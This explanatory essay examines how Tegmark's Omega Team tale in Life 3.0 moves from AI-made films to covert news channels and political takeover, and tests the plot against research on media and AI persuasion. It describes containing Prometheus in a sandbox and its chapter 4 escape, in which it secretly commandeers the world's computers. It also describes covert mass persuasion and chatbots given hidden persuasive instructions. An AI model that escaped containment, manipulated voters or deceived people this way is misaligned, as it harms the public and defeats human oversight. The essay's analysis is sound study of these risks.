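# The media and political-influence phase of the Omega Team tale in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

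## What is the Omega Team tale, and why does the takeover begin with films?

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a non-fiction book about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Tegmark is a Swedish-born physics professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies. The book opens with a fictional prelude, "The Tale of the Omega Team", in which a secret group inside an AI company builds a machine far more capable than any human and uses it to take control of the world. The science magazine Nautilus published an abridged version on September 25, 2017, as *The Last Invention of Man*.

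Tegmark seems to have aimed the tale at doubters. On the page before it (kept in Dunod's 2018 French edition, *La Vie 3.0*), he asks whether superhuman AI could arrive this century. Readers who answer no apparently go on to the tale, while those who answer yes can skip to chapter 1. He explains in a footnote that he assumed the economy and technology of his own day for simplicity, although most researchers then guessed that human-level AI was at least decades away. He expected the Omegas' plan to become easier as people could order more services online with no questions asked.

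### A hidden team and a very fast machine

The Omega Team works at a company that makes its money from narrow AI, programs that each do one kind of task. The team is trying to build general AI, and colleagues see "the Omegas" as likeable dreamers who are decades from succeeding. The Omegas encourage this impression because they are actually very close. Their chief executive chose them for idealism and ambition as well as talent, and has warned them that governments would kidnap people to stop the project or steal the code. They go ahead anyway because they think that if they don't do it first, someone less idealistic will. Tegmark thinks many physicists joined the Manhattan Project for the same reason.

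Their AI, Prometheus, starts out with one outstanding skill, programming AI systems. The Omegas concentrated on that skill because they accepted an argument that the British mathematician Irving Good made in 1965. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat humans at every intellectual activity would design better machines than humans can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

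In the tale, the intelligence explosion takes about a day. The Omegas switch Prometheus on at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, when it is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself once and is still subhuman. By two in the afternoon the fifth version has far exceeded the team's performance benchmarks, and by nightfall the Omegas have a tenth version, which they put to work earning money. Prometheus later becomes a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. In chapter 4 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark calls this kind of jump a fast takeoff, in which an AI goes from subhuman to vastly superhuman in days rather than decades.

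The Omegas first earn money through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where customers pay anonymous workers to transcribe recordings, classify images or describe web pages. Prometheus can do about half of these types of task acceptably. For each type, it writes a small program that can do nothing else. The Omegas run these programs on computers rented from Amazon's cloud division, behind thousands of worker accounts under invented names. Each dollar spent on computing earns more than two dollars in fees. Customers typically pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day, growing eightfold per day, or roughly 9% per hour. But the Omegas soon exhaust the supply of tasks, and they cannot earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention.

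Such returns also depend on having no competition. Tegmark points out that if other companies had software that could do the same work, they would drive the price of a task down to almost nothing.

In the prelude, a small group of people, the Omegas, take power with the help of an AI, Prometheus, and they stay in charge throughout. Prometheus answers questions, writes plans and produces content, and the Omegas decide what to do with them. Readers easily miss this. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book for New Left Review, Leonardo Impett gets the order of events right, from MTurk through films and a technology boom to politics, but he describes Prometheus as earning the money, publishing the films and manipulating the elections.

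### Why films and not games

A million dollars a day is enough for the next step but not to buy a business empire. The Omegas had recently enjoyed planning how to get rich as fast as possible once Prometheus was running, and they could choose from the whole digital economy, including games, music, films, software, books, shares and inventions.

The Omegas first considered investing in the stock market but decided against it. In the story, new rules on derivatives, introduced after a crash the year before, had limited their options. They also thought that, as owners of the world's first superintelligence, they would do better by investing in their own products than in other people's companies. Prometheus could have hacked into companies for inside information, but the Omegas thought the gain wasn't worth the attention it might draw.

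Computer games looked much better. Prometheus could handle the code, graphics and design, and could learn what each type of player likes from its copy of much of the web. The Omegas used *Skyrim* as their benchmark, a game that had grossed over $400 million in its first week in 2011. They believed Prometheus could make something at least as addictive in twenty-four hours with $1 million of rented computing. If the game brought in $250 million in a week, they would have doubled their stake about eight times in eight days, a return of about 3% per hour. That is slower growth than MTurk offered, but the games market is far larger, and with a suite of new games every day they expected to reach $10 billion before long.

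A cybersecurity specialist on the team talks them out of it because the Omegas do not know how Prometheus's goals will change as it rewrites itself. For the same reason, they practise boxing, which means keeping Prometheus cut off from the internet and limiting what goes in and out. The main system sits in a locked server room and can only send messages and documents to a computer that the Omegas control.

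Programs that Prometheus writes for use elsewhere are a harder problem, because nobody on the team can fully understand what a complicated one will do. It might, for instance, start copying itself across the internet. The Omegas run the MTurk programs in a simulated computer they call Pandora's Box, which has no keyboard, screen, loudspeaker or network. In the transcription jobs, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. After each job, the system wipes the box's memory and reinstalls the program so it can't learn anything from one job to the next.

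A graphics-heavy game cannot run in such a box because it needs full access to the customer's hardware. Every sale would therefore put unboxed code by Prometheus on a stranger's computer. A skilled player might also take the game apart, find Pandora's Box and get curious about its contents. The same reasoning rules out most other commercial software, a market that Tegmark puts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

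This leaves a few products that are valuable, purely digital (factories are slow) and easy for humans to inspect, including text and films. A person can watch a whole film and judge its content, which nobody can do with a million lines of unfamiliar code. The Omegas therefore regard films as safe to release, though Tegmark undermines that confidence later in the book.

Summaries of the tale often blur this decision. A set of online reading notes titled *Max Tegmark*, for example, lists video games with video and news as things Prometheus can design. It could design games, but the Omegas never sell one. The games business comes from a different story in chapter 4, in which Prometheus has broken free. It earns its first million on MTurk in a day, then sells the games that the Omegas had been afraid of. They bring in $250 million in the first week and $10 billion before long, exactly the sums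 the Omegas had hoped for. They also bear out the specialist's warning, because they give Prometheus access to a significant fraction of the world's computers and the data on them, and secretly use a fifth of their processor time for its calculations.

The Omegas began with films partly for the money. Tegmark writes that they also wanted a media company for the next stage of the plan, in which they add news channels and use them to win political power.

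### How the film company grows

The website, marketing plan and press releases are ready, and only the content is missing. On Sunday morning Prometheus is still bad at films because the Omegas have trained it for programming and dull piecework. It learns by watching films, and takes about a minute to get through a two-hour film, any book it is based on, and all its online reviews and ratings. After a few hundred films, it predicts quite well what reviews a film will get and how much different audiences will like it. It also writes its own reviews, which the Omegas find insightful on plot, acting, lighting and camera angles.

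The Omegas conclude that Prometheus will know what counts as success when it makes a film itself. This is reasonable but incomplete. A system that can predict how an audience will react can compare drafts and keep the one that scores best, but it still has to write scripts worth comparing. Tegmark treats writing them as just a skill that takes time to learn, and Prometheus learns it within the day.

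On Sunday night the team watches the result, an animated fantasy-comedy in the style of Disney's *Frozen*. Rendering it has used up most of that day's $1 million from MTurk. They laugh at the jokes, and some of them cry a little at the end. They chose animation because a film with lifelike human actors would make people ask who the actors were. Within weeks Prometheus can simulate actors that no viewer could tell from real people, but the Omegas still go no further than semi-realistic animated characters, which are good enough to compete with live-action television.

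The site opens the following Friday and looks something like Netflix or Hulu. At first it has three series of three episodes each, and new episodes arrive daily. Most run forty-five minutes and leave the viewer wanting to know what happens next. The first episode of every series is free and each later one costs 49 cents, with a discount for the whole series. During the first month the Omegas add dozens of series for every age group from toddlers to adults and expand into all the major languages. When a character speaks Italian, the lip movements match the words and the hand gestures are Italian.

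The company's great advantage over its rivals is its low costs. Better algorithms quickly reduce the computing each episode needs, and with production costs near zero, the Omegas can spend heavily on advertising. They buy the advertisements themselves, one of the jobs they do not trust Prometheus with. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month of launch. The company overtakes Netflix within two months, and after three it takes in over $100 million a day and begins to rival Disney and Time Warner.

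At the full price of 49 cents, $10 million a day means about 20 million paid episodes daily, and $100 million means about 200 million. The figures also give some idea of how much the Omegas' caution slows their growth. Income that rises tenfold in two months doubles about every eighteen days, compared with every eight hours on MTurk and a projected once a day from games.

### How the Omegas hide the source

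The Omegas need to explain how a studio with no visible staff can release new series every day. Their media company, which has no public link to them, claims to buy most of its programmes from independent producers, typically high-tech startups in poor regions. Its slogan, "Channeling the world's creative talent", supports this story. The fictitious suppliers are supposedly based in towns such as Tiruchchirappalli in southern India and Yakutsk in Siberia, which few curious journalists will bother to visit. The company employs a few people there in marketing and administration, who tell anyone who asks that the production team is at another site and isn't currently giving interviews.

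As the company succeeds, people speculate about how, and some correctly guess that it has a powerful AI. The Omegas spend a small fraction of their revenue on a disinformation campaign that Tegmark calls "fairly successful." Spokespeople in a stylish Manhattan office elaborate on the cover stories. The company hires real screenwriters around the world, none of whom has heard of Prometheus, to develop new series. The network of subcontractors is so tangled that most employees assume people elsewhere are doing most of the work.

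The Omegas hide their computers the same way. To avoid renting suspicious amounts of cloud capacity, they have engineers build large data centres through seemingly unrelated shell companies. Prometheus draws up the blueprints, and the staff believe they run an ordinary commercial cloud service. Later, when the Omegas move into batteries, solar panels and medicines, they give hired scientists research reports written by Prometheus and pretend they came from colleagues at other sites. So thousands of people can work for the Omegas without lying to anyone, because they believe the cover story themselves.

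### From launch to world control

Tegmark dates the events of the first day almost to the hour and those of the film company to the month. The last date he gives is about two years in, when the news channels move from earning trust to persuasion. He does not date the elections that follow, the rise of the Humanitarian Alliance, or the end of the story. The Alliance is a non-governmental body, backed by the Omegas' companies, that ends up acting as a world government. Tegmark classes the ending as a unipolar outcome, one in which a single entity controls the Earth. In chapter 4 he says the Omegas took "many years" to complete the takeover.

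| When | What happens | How exact the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9 a.m. | The Omegas start Prometheus | Day and hour, no year |
| Friday, nightfall | Version 10.0 begins to earn money on MTurk | Given |
| Sunday night | The Omegas watch the first film | Given |
| The next Friday | The film site opens | Given |
| Within one month | Revenue reaches $10 million a day | Given, counting from "launch" |
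| After two months | The company overtakes Netflix | Given |
| After three months | Revenue passes $100 million a day | Given |
| Within a year | The Omegas add news channels | Upper limit only |
| Within two years | Their engineers produce the best computer hardware in the world | Upper limit only |
| About two years | The news channels begin to persuade | Approximate |
| Later | Parties with the Omegas' programme win elections in country after country | Vague |
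| Later still | The Humanitarian Alliance takes over the work of governments | Vague ("as time passed") |
| The end | A single power runs the planet | Vague ("many years", in chapter 4) |

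## How do the news channels turn trust into political power?

The film company brings in money and viewers, and within a year of launch the Omegas use both to start news channels worldwide. Tegmark divides their news strategy into two stages. During the trust phase, the channels earn a reputation for good reporting. The persuasion phase begins about two years after Prometheus's launch, when the channels start using that reputation to change political opinions.

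### News that loses money on purpose

The news channels earn nothing, because they carry no advertising and anyone with an internet connection can watch them for free. The Omegas call them a public service and cover their losses with money from the entertainment business. High salaries attract talented journalists and investigative reporters, who often expose scandals that viewers care about. The channels can also afford thorough regional and local coverage.

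A website pays the public for anything newsworthy, from local corruption to a heartwarming event. The channels are usually first with a story, and people assume that these tips are the reason. Often Prometheus has found the story itself by monitoring the internet in real time, and the Omegas credit it to a citizen journalist. Tegmark doesn't explain how an AI in a locked room with no internet connection does this. Presumably the Omegas constantly bring in fresh data.

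According to Tegmark, the Omegas can spend far more on news than any journalistic effort in history. Their film company brings in $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year. The New York Times Company's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives total operating costs of $2.39 billion, which also cover sports, puzzles, recipes and printing. A tenth of the film revenue would cover those costs about one and a half times. Spending far more than the Times would take a larger share, but the Omegas can afford it because their films cost almost nothing to make.

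The BBC World Service is closer to what the Omegas are building, since it broadcasts news in many languages and has public funding. It has 43 language services, including English, and a 2025–26 budget of £358 million, according to the National Audit Office's *The BBC World Service's savings programmes* (2025). At about $1.30 to the pound, that budget is $465 million, so the Omegas could run nearly eight such services on $3.65 billion. The service reaches over 300 million people a week, according to the chair's opening remarks at the British parliamentary hearing recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *The BBC World Service's savings programmes* (2026). At the same cost per head, $3.65 billion would reach more than two billion people, although the last billion would surely be harder to win than the first.

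Rival news companies cannot keep up with a competitor that has more money and gives its product away. As they lose viewers, more and more of them sell their news channels, usually to a consortium that later turns out to belong to the Omegas. Real newsrooms would already be weakened before they faced such a competitor. The National Audit Office found that the BBC World Service's funding had fallen by 21% in real terms in four years, and that its savings programmes had cut an estimated 480 full-time posts.

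### True reports from a hidden owner

The channels deceive viewers by hiding who owns them and where some of their stories come from, and through what they leave out. Nothing in the tale suggests that they broadcast false reports. The scandals are real and the reporters are good at their jobs, so someone who checked the stories one by one would find little to correct.

Ownership matters most in countries with strong political divisions, where people are used to partisan news. There the Omegas run a separate channel for each faction, supposedly under different owners, and gradually win its trust. Where they can, they use proxies to buy the most influential existing channels, then remove the advertisements and bring in their own content. This keeps the audience's old loyalties intact. A viewer who distrusts one channel may check its story against the other side's, but agreement between the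 two proves very little if the Omegas own both.

Falsely crediting reports to citizen journalists is a smaller lie. It doesn't make the reports less accurate, but it hides how much Prometheus can see and makes the channels look like the work of ordinary people.

To stay on air in countries with censorship, the Omegas at first accept whatever the government demands and leave out some stories. Their internal slogan is "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." Prometheus tells them which politicians to present in a good light and which they can safely expose, usually corrupt local ones. A channel may therefore expose a mayor while protecting a minister. Prometheus also advises the Omegas on whom to bribe and how. The bribes help keep the channels running, but they are ordinary corruption and have nothing to do with the quality of the reporting.

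By the end of the trust phase, the Omegas' channels are the most trusted news sources in the world. Even where governments have kept them from a mass audience, their stories spread by word of mouth.

### From a softer tone to persuasion sequences

The persuasion begins during the trust phase, when observant viewers notice a slight push towards the political centre. Channels for rival audiences, in the United States and Russia or in India and Pakistan, still criticise the other side, but they focus on concrete disputes over money and power and run fewer personal attacks, scare stories and weak rumours. Many people would call this better journalism, which makes it hard to object to.

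Once the second phase begins in earnest, the channels often run touching stories about the hardships of old enemies. Investigative reporters show that many of the loudest advocates of conflict profit from it. Several blockbuster films show a nuclear war, started by accident or on purpose, followed by nuclear winter, collapse and mass starvation, and documentaries explain what a nuclear winter would do to each country. The channels also give scientists and politicians who favour de-escalation plenty of airtime to discuss new studies of what might help. Political support then grows for smaller arsenals and for taking missiles off hair-trigger alert.

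The money for those studies comes from scientific organisations that have received large donations from new technology companies. The Omegas secretly control these companies, so they are in effect paying for the research, the programme that reports it and the film that frightened the audience. The studies may be sound, but a viewer who hears the same message from a scientist, a newsreader and a film director will probably assume the three sources are independent. The climate coverage involves a plainer conflict of interest, because it urges governments to invest in renewable energy and highlights breakthroughs that came from Prometheus.

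Meanwhile the Omegas sell online courses on almost everything. Prometheus works out what a person already knows, finds the fastest way to teach them more while keeping them interested, and makes videos, readings and exercises to match. The students range from a forty-year-old learning to read to a biologist with a doctorate who wants the latest on cancer immunotherapy. Many of the courses are free, and teachers use them in their classrooms.

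The same skill produces what Tegmark calls persuasion sequences, which are chains of videos. Each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch another, on a related topic, that is likely to convince them further. The second effect matters as much as the first. Suppose every video shifts opinion by the same amount and half the viewers go on after each one. The average viewer then sees two videos. If nine in ten go on, the average rises to ten, and the sequence shifts opinion five times as far even though no single video is more convincing. The film company's cliffhangers were practice at keeping viewers watching.

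Tegmark's example is a conflict between two nations. Historical documentaries appear separately in both countries and give a more nuanced account of how the conflict began and how each side behaved. News stories explain who on the viewer's side gains from continuing the conflict and which techniques they use. Likeable characters from the other nation appear in popular shows, and Tegmark compares them with the sympathetic minority characters who helped the civil rights and gay rights movements. All of this is mass media that a whole country could watch. Tegmark describes the courses as personal, but he never shows a persuasion sequence built for one viewer.

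### The seven slogans

Political commentators soon notice growing support for a programme built around seven slogans. Most of the slogans sound familiar, and each is backed by respectable arguments. Tegmark writes that their underlying purpose is to erode every existing power structure in the world.

| Slogan | Effect on existing power |
|---|---|
| Democracy | Gives the Omegas' business empire more influence over who becomes a leader |
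| Tax cuts | Shrink national budgets |
| Government social service cuts | Leave needs that companies can meet instead |
| Military spending cuts | Reduce the armed strength of states and the income of military contractors |
| Free trade | Exposes established firms to competitors that have Prometheus behind them |
| Open borders | Weaken the state (Tegmark does not say how) |
| Socially responsible companies | Take over services that governments provided or should have provided |

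Tegmark explains only the first and last of these individually. He says the five in between erode state power. Most of the detail in the table comes from other parts of the tale.

Democracy helps the Omegas take over the world because elected leaders, unlike dictators, need voters' approval, and the Omegas have the best means of reaching voters. Political parties and faith groups used to shape opinion too, but they have nothing to match the Omegas' media.

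The slogans also support one another. Tax cuts leave governments with less money for services, so services get worse or disappear. Omega-owned companies then provide better services. Grateful voters see less reason to pay taxes, and the next round of cuts is easier to pass.

### Why the left and the right both fail to resist

Many powerful people lose from these changes. Military contractors lose orders as conflicts subside. Most of the Omegas' new companies stay off the stock market, saying that shareholders would object to their spending on communities. As these companies take business from listed ones, the market keeps falling, which hurts both rich investors and ordinary people with pension funds. Investment firms' trading programs no longer work, because someone always seems to outsmart them. The Omegas are apparently now trading stocks, which they had decided against at the start.

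The losers cannot agree on what to demand. The Omegas have taken most of the traditional right's slogans. The right can hardly oppose tax cuts, even though they mainly help its supporters' high-tech competitors. Nearly every old industry wants a bailout, but governments have little money left, so the industries fight one another for it while the media portray them as obsolete. The traditional left opposes free trade and cuts to social services, but it welcomes lower military spending and less poverty, and it cannot deny that services have improved since companies took them over. Events also move too fast for anyone to organise a joint response.

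Services improve through what Tegmark calls community projects. The Omegas' technology companies spend a significant fraction of their profits on hiring people for local work, often people whose employers those companies have disrupted. Prometheus identifies the jobs that would most benefit the workers and the community at the least cost. In places with good public services, the projects focus on culture, caregiving and community life. In poorer regions, they also build and run schools, clinics, affordable housing and basic infrastructure. Local politicians receive generous donations and favourable publicity for encouraging the projects.

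The benefits are real, and polls repeatedly find that most voters think their lives are getting better. Voters who reward the Omegas' allies are therefore judging partly by their own experience. But they don't know that the company that replaced them with a robot has the same owner as the one that then hired them.

### What would it cost to win over the poorest half of the world?

Tegmark's explanation for the polls is that the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income before Prometheus, so the Omegas' companies could win this group's votes by sharing a modest fraction of their profits.

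The book came out in 2017, when world output was $81.95 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025). If we treat output as income, the poorest half's 4% share was about $3.3 trillion, so doubling their income would cost another $3.3 trillion a year. The media company's annual revenue of $36.5 billion would cover 1.1% of that, or $13 a year for each of the 2.8 billion adults who now make up the poorest half. Even a 10% rise in their income would cost about nine times the company's revenue.

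The votes therefore depend on the technology companies as well as the media. The world's 500 largest companies made a combined profit of $3.39 trillion in 2025, their best year so far, according to Fortune's *The World's Largest Companies* (2026). Doubling the income of the poorest half would take almost all of that profit. If a "modest fraction" means a fifth, the Omegas' companies would need profits of about $16 trillion a year, which is a fifth of world output in 2017. Such profits are conceivable within the story, where the Omegas lead in almost every technology and their robots gradually replace most workers in industries from farming to retail. But they would mean that the Omegas already own a large part of the economy by the time of the landslides.

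The 4% itself looks too low. WID.world's *Global Economic Inequality*, the first chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026, puts the poorest half's share of world income at 8% in 2025 (about $5,100 a year per adult), up from 6% in 1980. For 2016, close to the book's date, *The elephant curve of global inequality and growth* (Alvaredo, Chancel and colleagues, 2017) estimates the share at nearly 10% at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, and 6% at market exchange rates. The market rate suits this calculation better, because the Omegas earn their money all over the world and would have to convert it into local currencies.

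| Share of the poorest half | World output used | Yearly cost of doubling it | Part covered by media revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Tegmark) | $81.95 trillion (2017) | $3.3 trillion | 1.1% |
| 6% (Alvaredo and colleagues, market rates) | $81.95 trillion (2017) | $4.9 trillion | 0.7% |
| 8% (WID.world) | $118.35 trillion (2025) | $9.5 trillion | 0.4% |

The 2025 output figure comes from the World Bank, as republished in *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) by FRED, an American database of economic statistics. The last row probably overstates the cost somewhat, because WID.world's 8% seems to adjust for local prices and the output figure does not. Even so, using a more accurate share makes the plan more expensive. Tegmark's basic point still holds, because 8% of world income is little for half of humanity, and a company that controlled much of the economy could afford to add to it.

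A bigger problem is that the world's poorest half is spread unevenly across electorates. Alvaredo and colleagues found that in 2016 most Indians were in the lower part of the world income distribution and Africans were concentrated in the bottom quarter. Sharing profits with the poorest half could decide an election in India, but it would reach few voters in Germany or Canada. In rich countries, the Omegas would have to win with jobs for displaced workers, better local services and the media, and the 4% explains little there.

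### From elections to the Humanitarian Alliance

In country after country, parties that have adopted the seven slogans win by a landslide. They present themselves as centrist, attacking the right as greedy and fond of conflict and the left as wasteful and hostile to innovation. These attacks seem inconsistent with the news channels' years of calming people down. Almost nobody realises that Prometheus has picked the people the Omegas groom as candidates and used all its influence to get them elected. Tegmark doesn't say whether the candidates themselves know who is behind them.

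The Omegas' companies then set up the Humanitarian Alliance, which finds and funds the most valuable humanitarian projects worldwide. Its official purpose is to coordinate the community projects better. Nearly all of the Omegas' businesses soon support it, and it expands into countries that had largely missed the technology boom. Prometheus secretly writes its project plans and ranks them by how much good they do per dollar.

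Before Prometheus, a growing movement had called for a universal basic income, a tax-funded payment to everyone, to address unemployment caused by technology. The movement collapses because the Omegas' companies are in effect already providing one. The Alliance gives people work that serves its own cause rather than simply handing out cash, and much of the world's population becomes grateful and loyal to it, often more than to their own governments. A basic income would have given people a reason to value the state, because the state would have paid it.

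As taxes fall, national budgets shrink until the Alliance's budget is far larger than all of them combined. The Alliance provides the best schools, social services and infrastructure. Armies seem largely unnecessary because the media have defused the conflicts between nations and prosperity has removed most of their causes. Governments still exist but have less and less to do, and the Alliance increasingly acts as a world government. Voters chose the parties that made this possible, but the tale never mentions a vote on the Alliance itself.

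Carefully orchestrated coups or mass uprisings remove the few dictators and others who violently resist the Omegas and turn down their money. Tegmark covers this in a single sentence and does not say who organises the coups or supplies the weapons. The channels might have contributed to the uprisings, since their stories had spread even where governments tried to keep them out. But a coup depends on a small number of armed people, so the Omegas could arrange one without changing the public's mind.

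## Would audiences and voters be moved this far?

The Omegas use force only against a few holdouts, so the takeover depends on how far films and news can move ordinary voters. Researchers have tested most parts of this plan separately, including whether entertainment affects later voting, whether drama reduces hostility between groups, whether a slanted news channel wins votes, and how well AI persuades. They usually find some effect, but a much smaller one than the Omegas' plan would require.

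### Entertainment first, votes later

The nearest real counterpart to the Omegas' film company is Mediaset, the television network of Silvio Berlusconi, who became Italy's prime minister in 1994. During the 1980s, Mediaset showed foreign series, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, and it had no news programmes until 1991. It reached only about half of Italy's population in 1985, but almost everyone by 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) uses this uneven early coverage. It calculates the strength of the 1985 signal across Italy's 8,100 municipalities from technical data on 1,710 transmitters, then compares nearby places where the terrain happened to help or block reception.

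In places with early access, Berlusconi's party won about 1 percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections, until 2008. The effect was close to 10 points among people who first received the channels before the age of 10 or after 55, the groups that watched the most television. As adults, the children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests and were less interested in politics, which Durante and colleagues think left them more open to populist language. The older viewers grew attached to the network and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi.

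The Omegas hope viewers will move from entertainment to news, much as the older viewers did. But loyalty to a film company helps a news channel only if viewers connect the two, and in divided countries the Omegas hide who owns what. The children's path is a poor fit for a company that also sells the world's best courses.

The Italian figures may understate how much entertainment can sway voters. They measure only the effect of a few extra years of exposure, since everyone eventually got the channels. By his own account, Berlusconi also had no plans to enter politics at the time, so nobody had designed the programmes to win votes.

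### Drama between hostile groups

Tegmark's persuasion sequences include likeable characters from the enemy nation. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested a similar idea in Rwanda, ten years after the genocide. A radio soap opera called *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") followed two fictional communities whose history resembled that of the Hutu and Tutsi, and a couple from opposite sides. Paluck recruited 480 adults in 12 communities. Half the communities, chosen at random, heard this drama, and the other half heard a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, research assistants played each group four twenty-minute episodes.

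The drama changed listeners' views of how people do and should behave, but it did not bring their personal beliefs closer to its messages. Paluck estimates that someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group would have roughly a 40% chance after a year of the programme. Listeners also showed a little more empathy for other Rwandans, including prisoners and genocide survivors. However, they were no more likely than the control group to think that violence builds up gradually or that marriage between groups brings peace, and they were less likely to believe that people recover from trauma.

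The reconciliation groups also became more willing to disagree. When the researchers gave each community a stereo to share, the health groups mostly accepted the first suggestion, to hand it to a local official, but the reconciliation groups argued about it.

This may be enough to calm a conflict, because people who think their neighbours favour peace may behave peacefully whatever they privately believe. It is less useful in an election, where people vote in secret. A habit of open dissent could also cause the Omegas trouble. Paluck suspects that listening in a group mattered to the results, and most people presumably stream the Omegas' series at home. Her study ended after a year, so it doesn't show whether the new norms lasted.

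### What a news channel does to votes

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by November 2000. Which towns had it depended largely on deals with local cable companies. They found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News was available. Those towns had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed, which makes coincidence less likely.

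Nationally, this came to about 200,000 votes, probably enough to decide the very close 2000 election. DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated a persuasion rate, the share of non-Republican viewers whom the channel convinced to vote Republican. It was 3 to 8% counting anyone who remembered watching in the past week, and 11 to 28% counting only people whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels and had not shrunk by 2004.

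Broockman and Kalla, two American political scientists, found 763 regular Fox News viewers who were willing to try another channel, and offered a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN in September 2020. These viewers had to pass quizzes on what they had seen, and watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Lempinen (2022) in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*. They came to see COVID-19 as a more serious threat and became more supportive of voting by mail. Their ratings of Donald Trump fell by 3 points, but the researchers told Ayuko Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they saw no effect on how people voted for president. Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox News and to their old opinions. The *Journal of Politics* published the study in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates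 Attitudes*.

Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to what each network leaves out. Fox News reported little about Trump's mistakes, and CNN reported little about his successes. This supports the Omegas' policy of telling the truth but not always the whole truth, since omissions alone can give viewers a different picture of the world. Trust was harder to win, as after a month the paid viewers thought less of Fox News but no better of CNN. The Omegas allow more time, spending at least a year on the trust phase.

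The return to old opinions could mean that the Omegas' influence would fade soon after people stopped watching. But the Fox viewers had a rival channel to go back to. The Omegas may own the rival channels too, in which case their influence could last longer.

### Chatbots that argue

People made all the programmes in these studies. The evidence on AI comes mostly from typed conversations, whereas the Omegas rely mainly on video that is the same for every viewer. Two large studies appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*.

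The *Science* study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Across three experiments, British adults rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a particular position. From 76,977 responses, they estimated that the average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

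Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one experiment, and 52% more persuasive in another. The message alone therefore achieved roughly two thirds of the effect, which is encouraging for the Omegas because their videos can't hold a conversation. But the participants were taking a paid survey with the message in front of them. A month after talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, people had kept 36% to 42% of the original change in their views.

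The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but accuracy suffered. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

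The persuasion does not seem to have depended on the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. The Omegas might therefore be able to persuade people with true reports alone, as long as Prometheus can find enough useful facts.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. This makes Tegmark's choice of mass media more plausible, because the Omegas would lose little by showing a whole country the same film.

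The *Nature* study, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. A short chat with an AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might not carry over to a real campaign. It also quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that such models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful.

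AI has since beaten some of the best human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. In a later experiment, the AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

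Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. A news report or film runs at the speed of ordinary speech, so on television Prometheus would probably lose this advantage and have to win by choosing better stories and arguments.

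### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

In most of these experiments, participants agree to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried something closer to the Omegas' hidden persuasion. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some of them got a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, it argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest kept the normal chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

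The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have gained 21 percentage points, while the hidden persuasion would have gained about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that 40% of the users in the hidden group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page. The Omegas could avoid this problem because a broadcaster decides what its programmes are about. But brief mentions also had little effect on the people who saw them. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

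The results are also discouraging for the trust phase. During the first four weeks, users' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale and overtook their trust in AI generally. Those who trusted it seemed to move somewhat more later on, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Users in the hidden group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The Omegas' viewers, however, trust what they take to be human journalists, so their attitude to AI would matter only if the secret came out.

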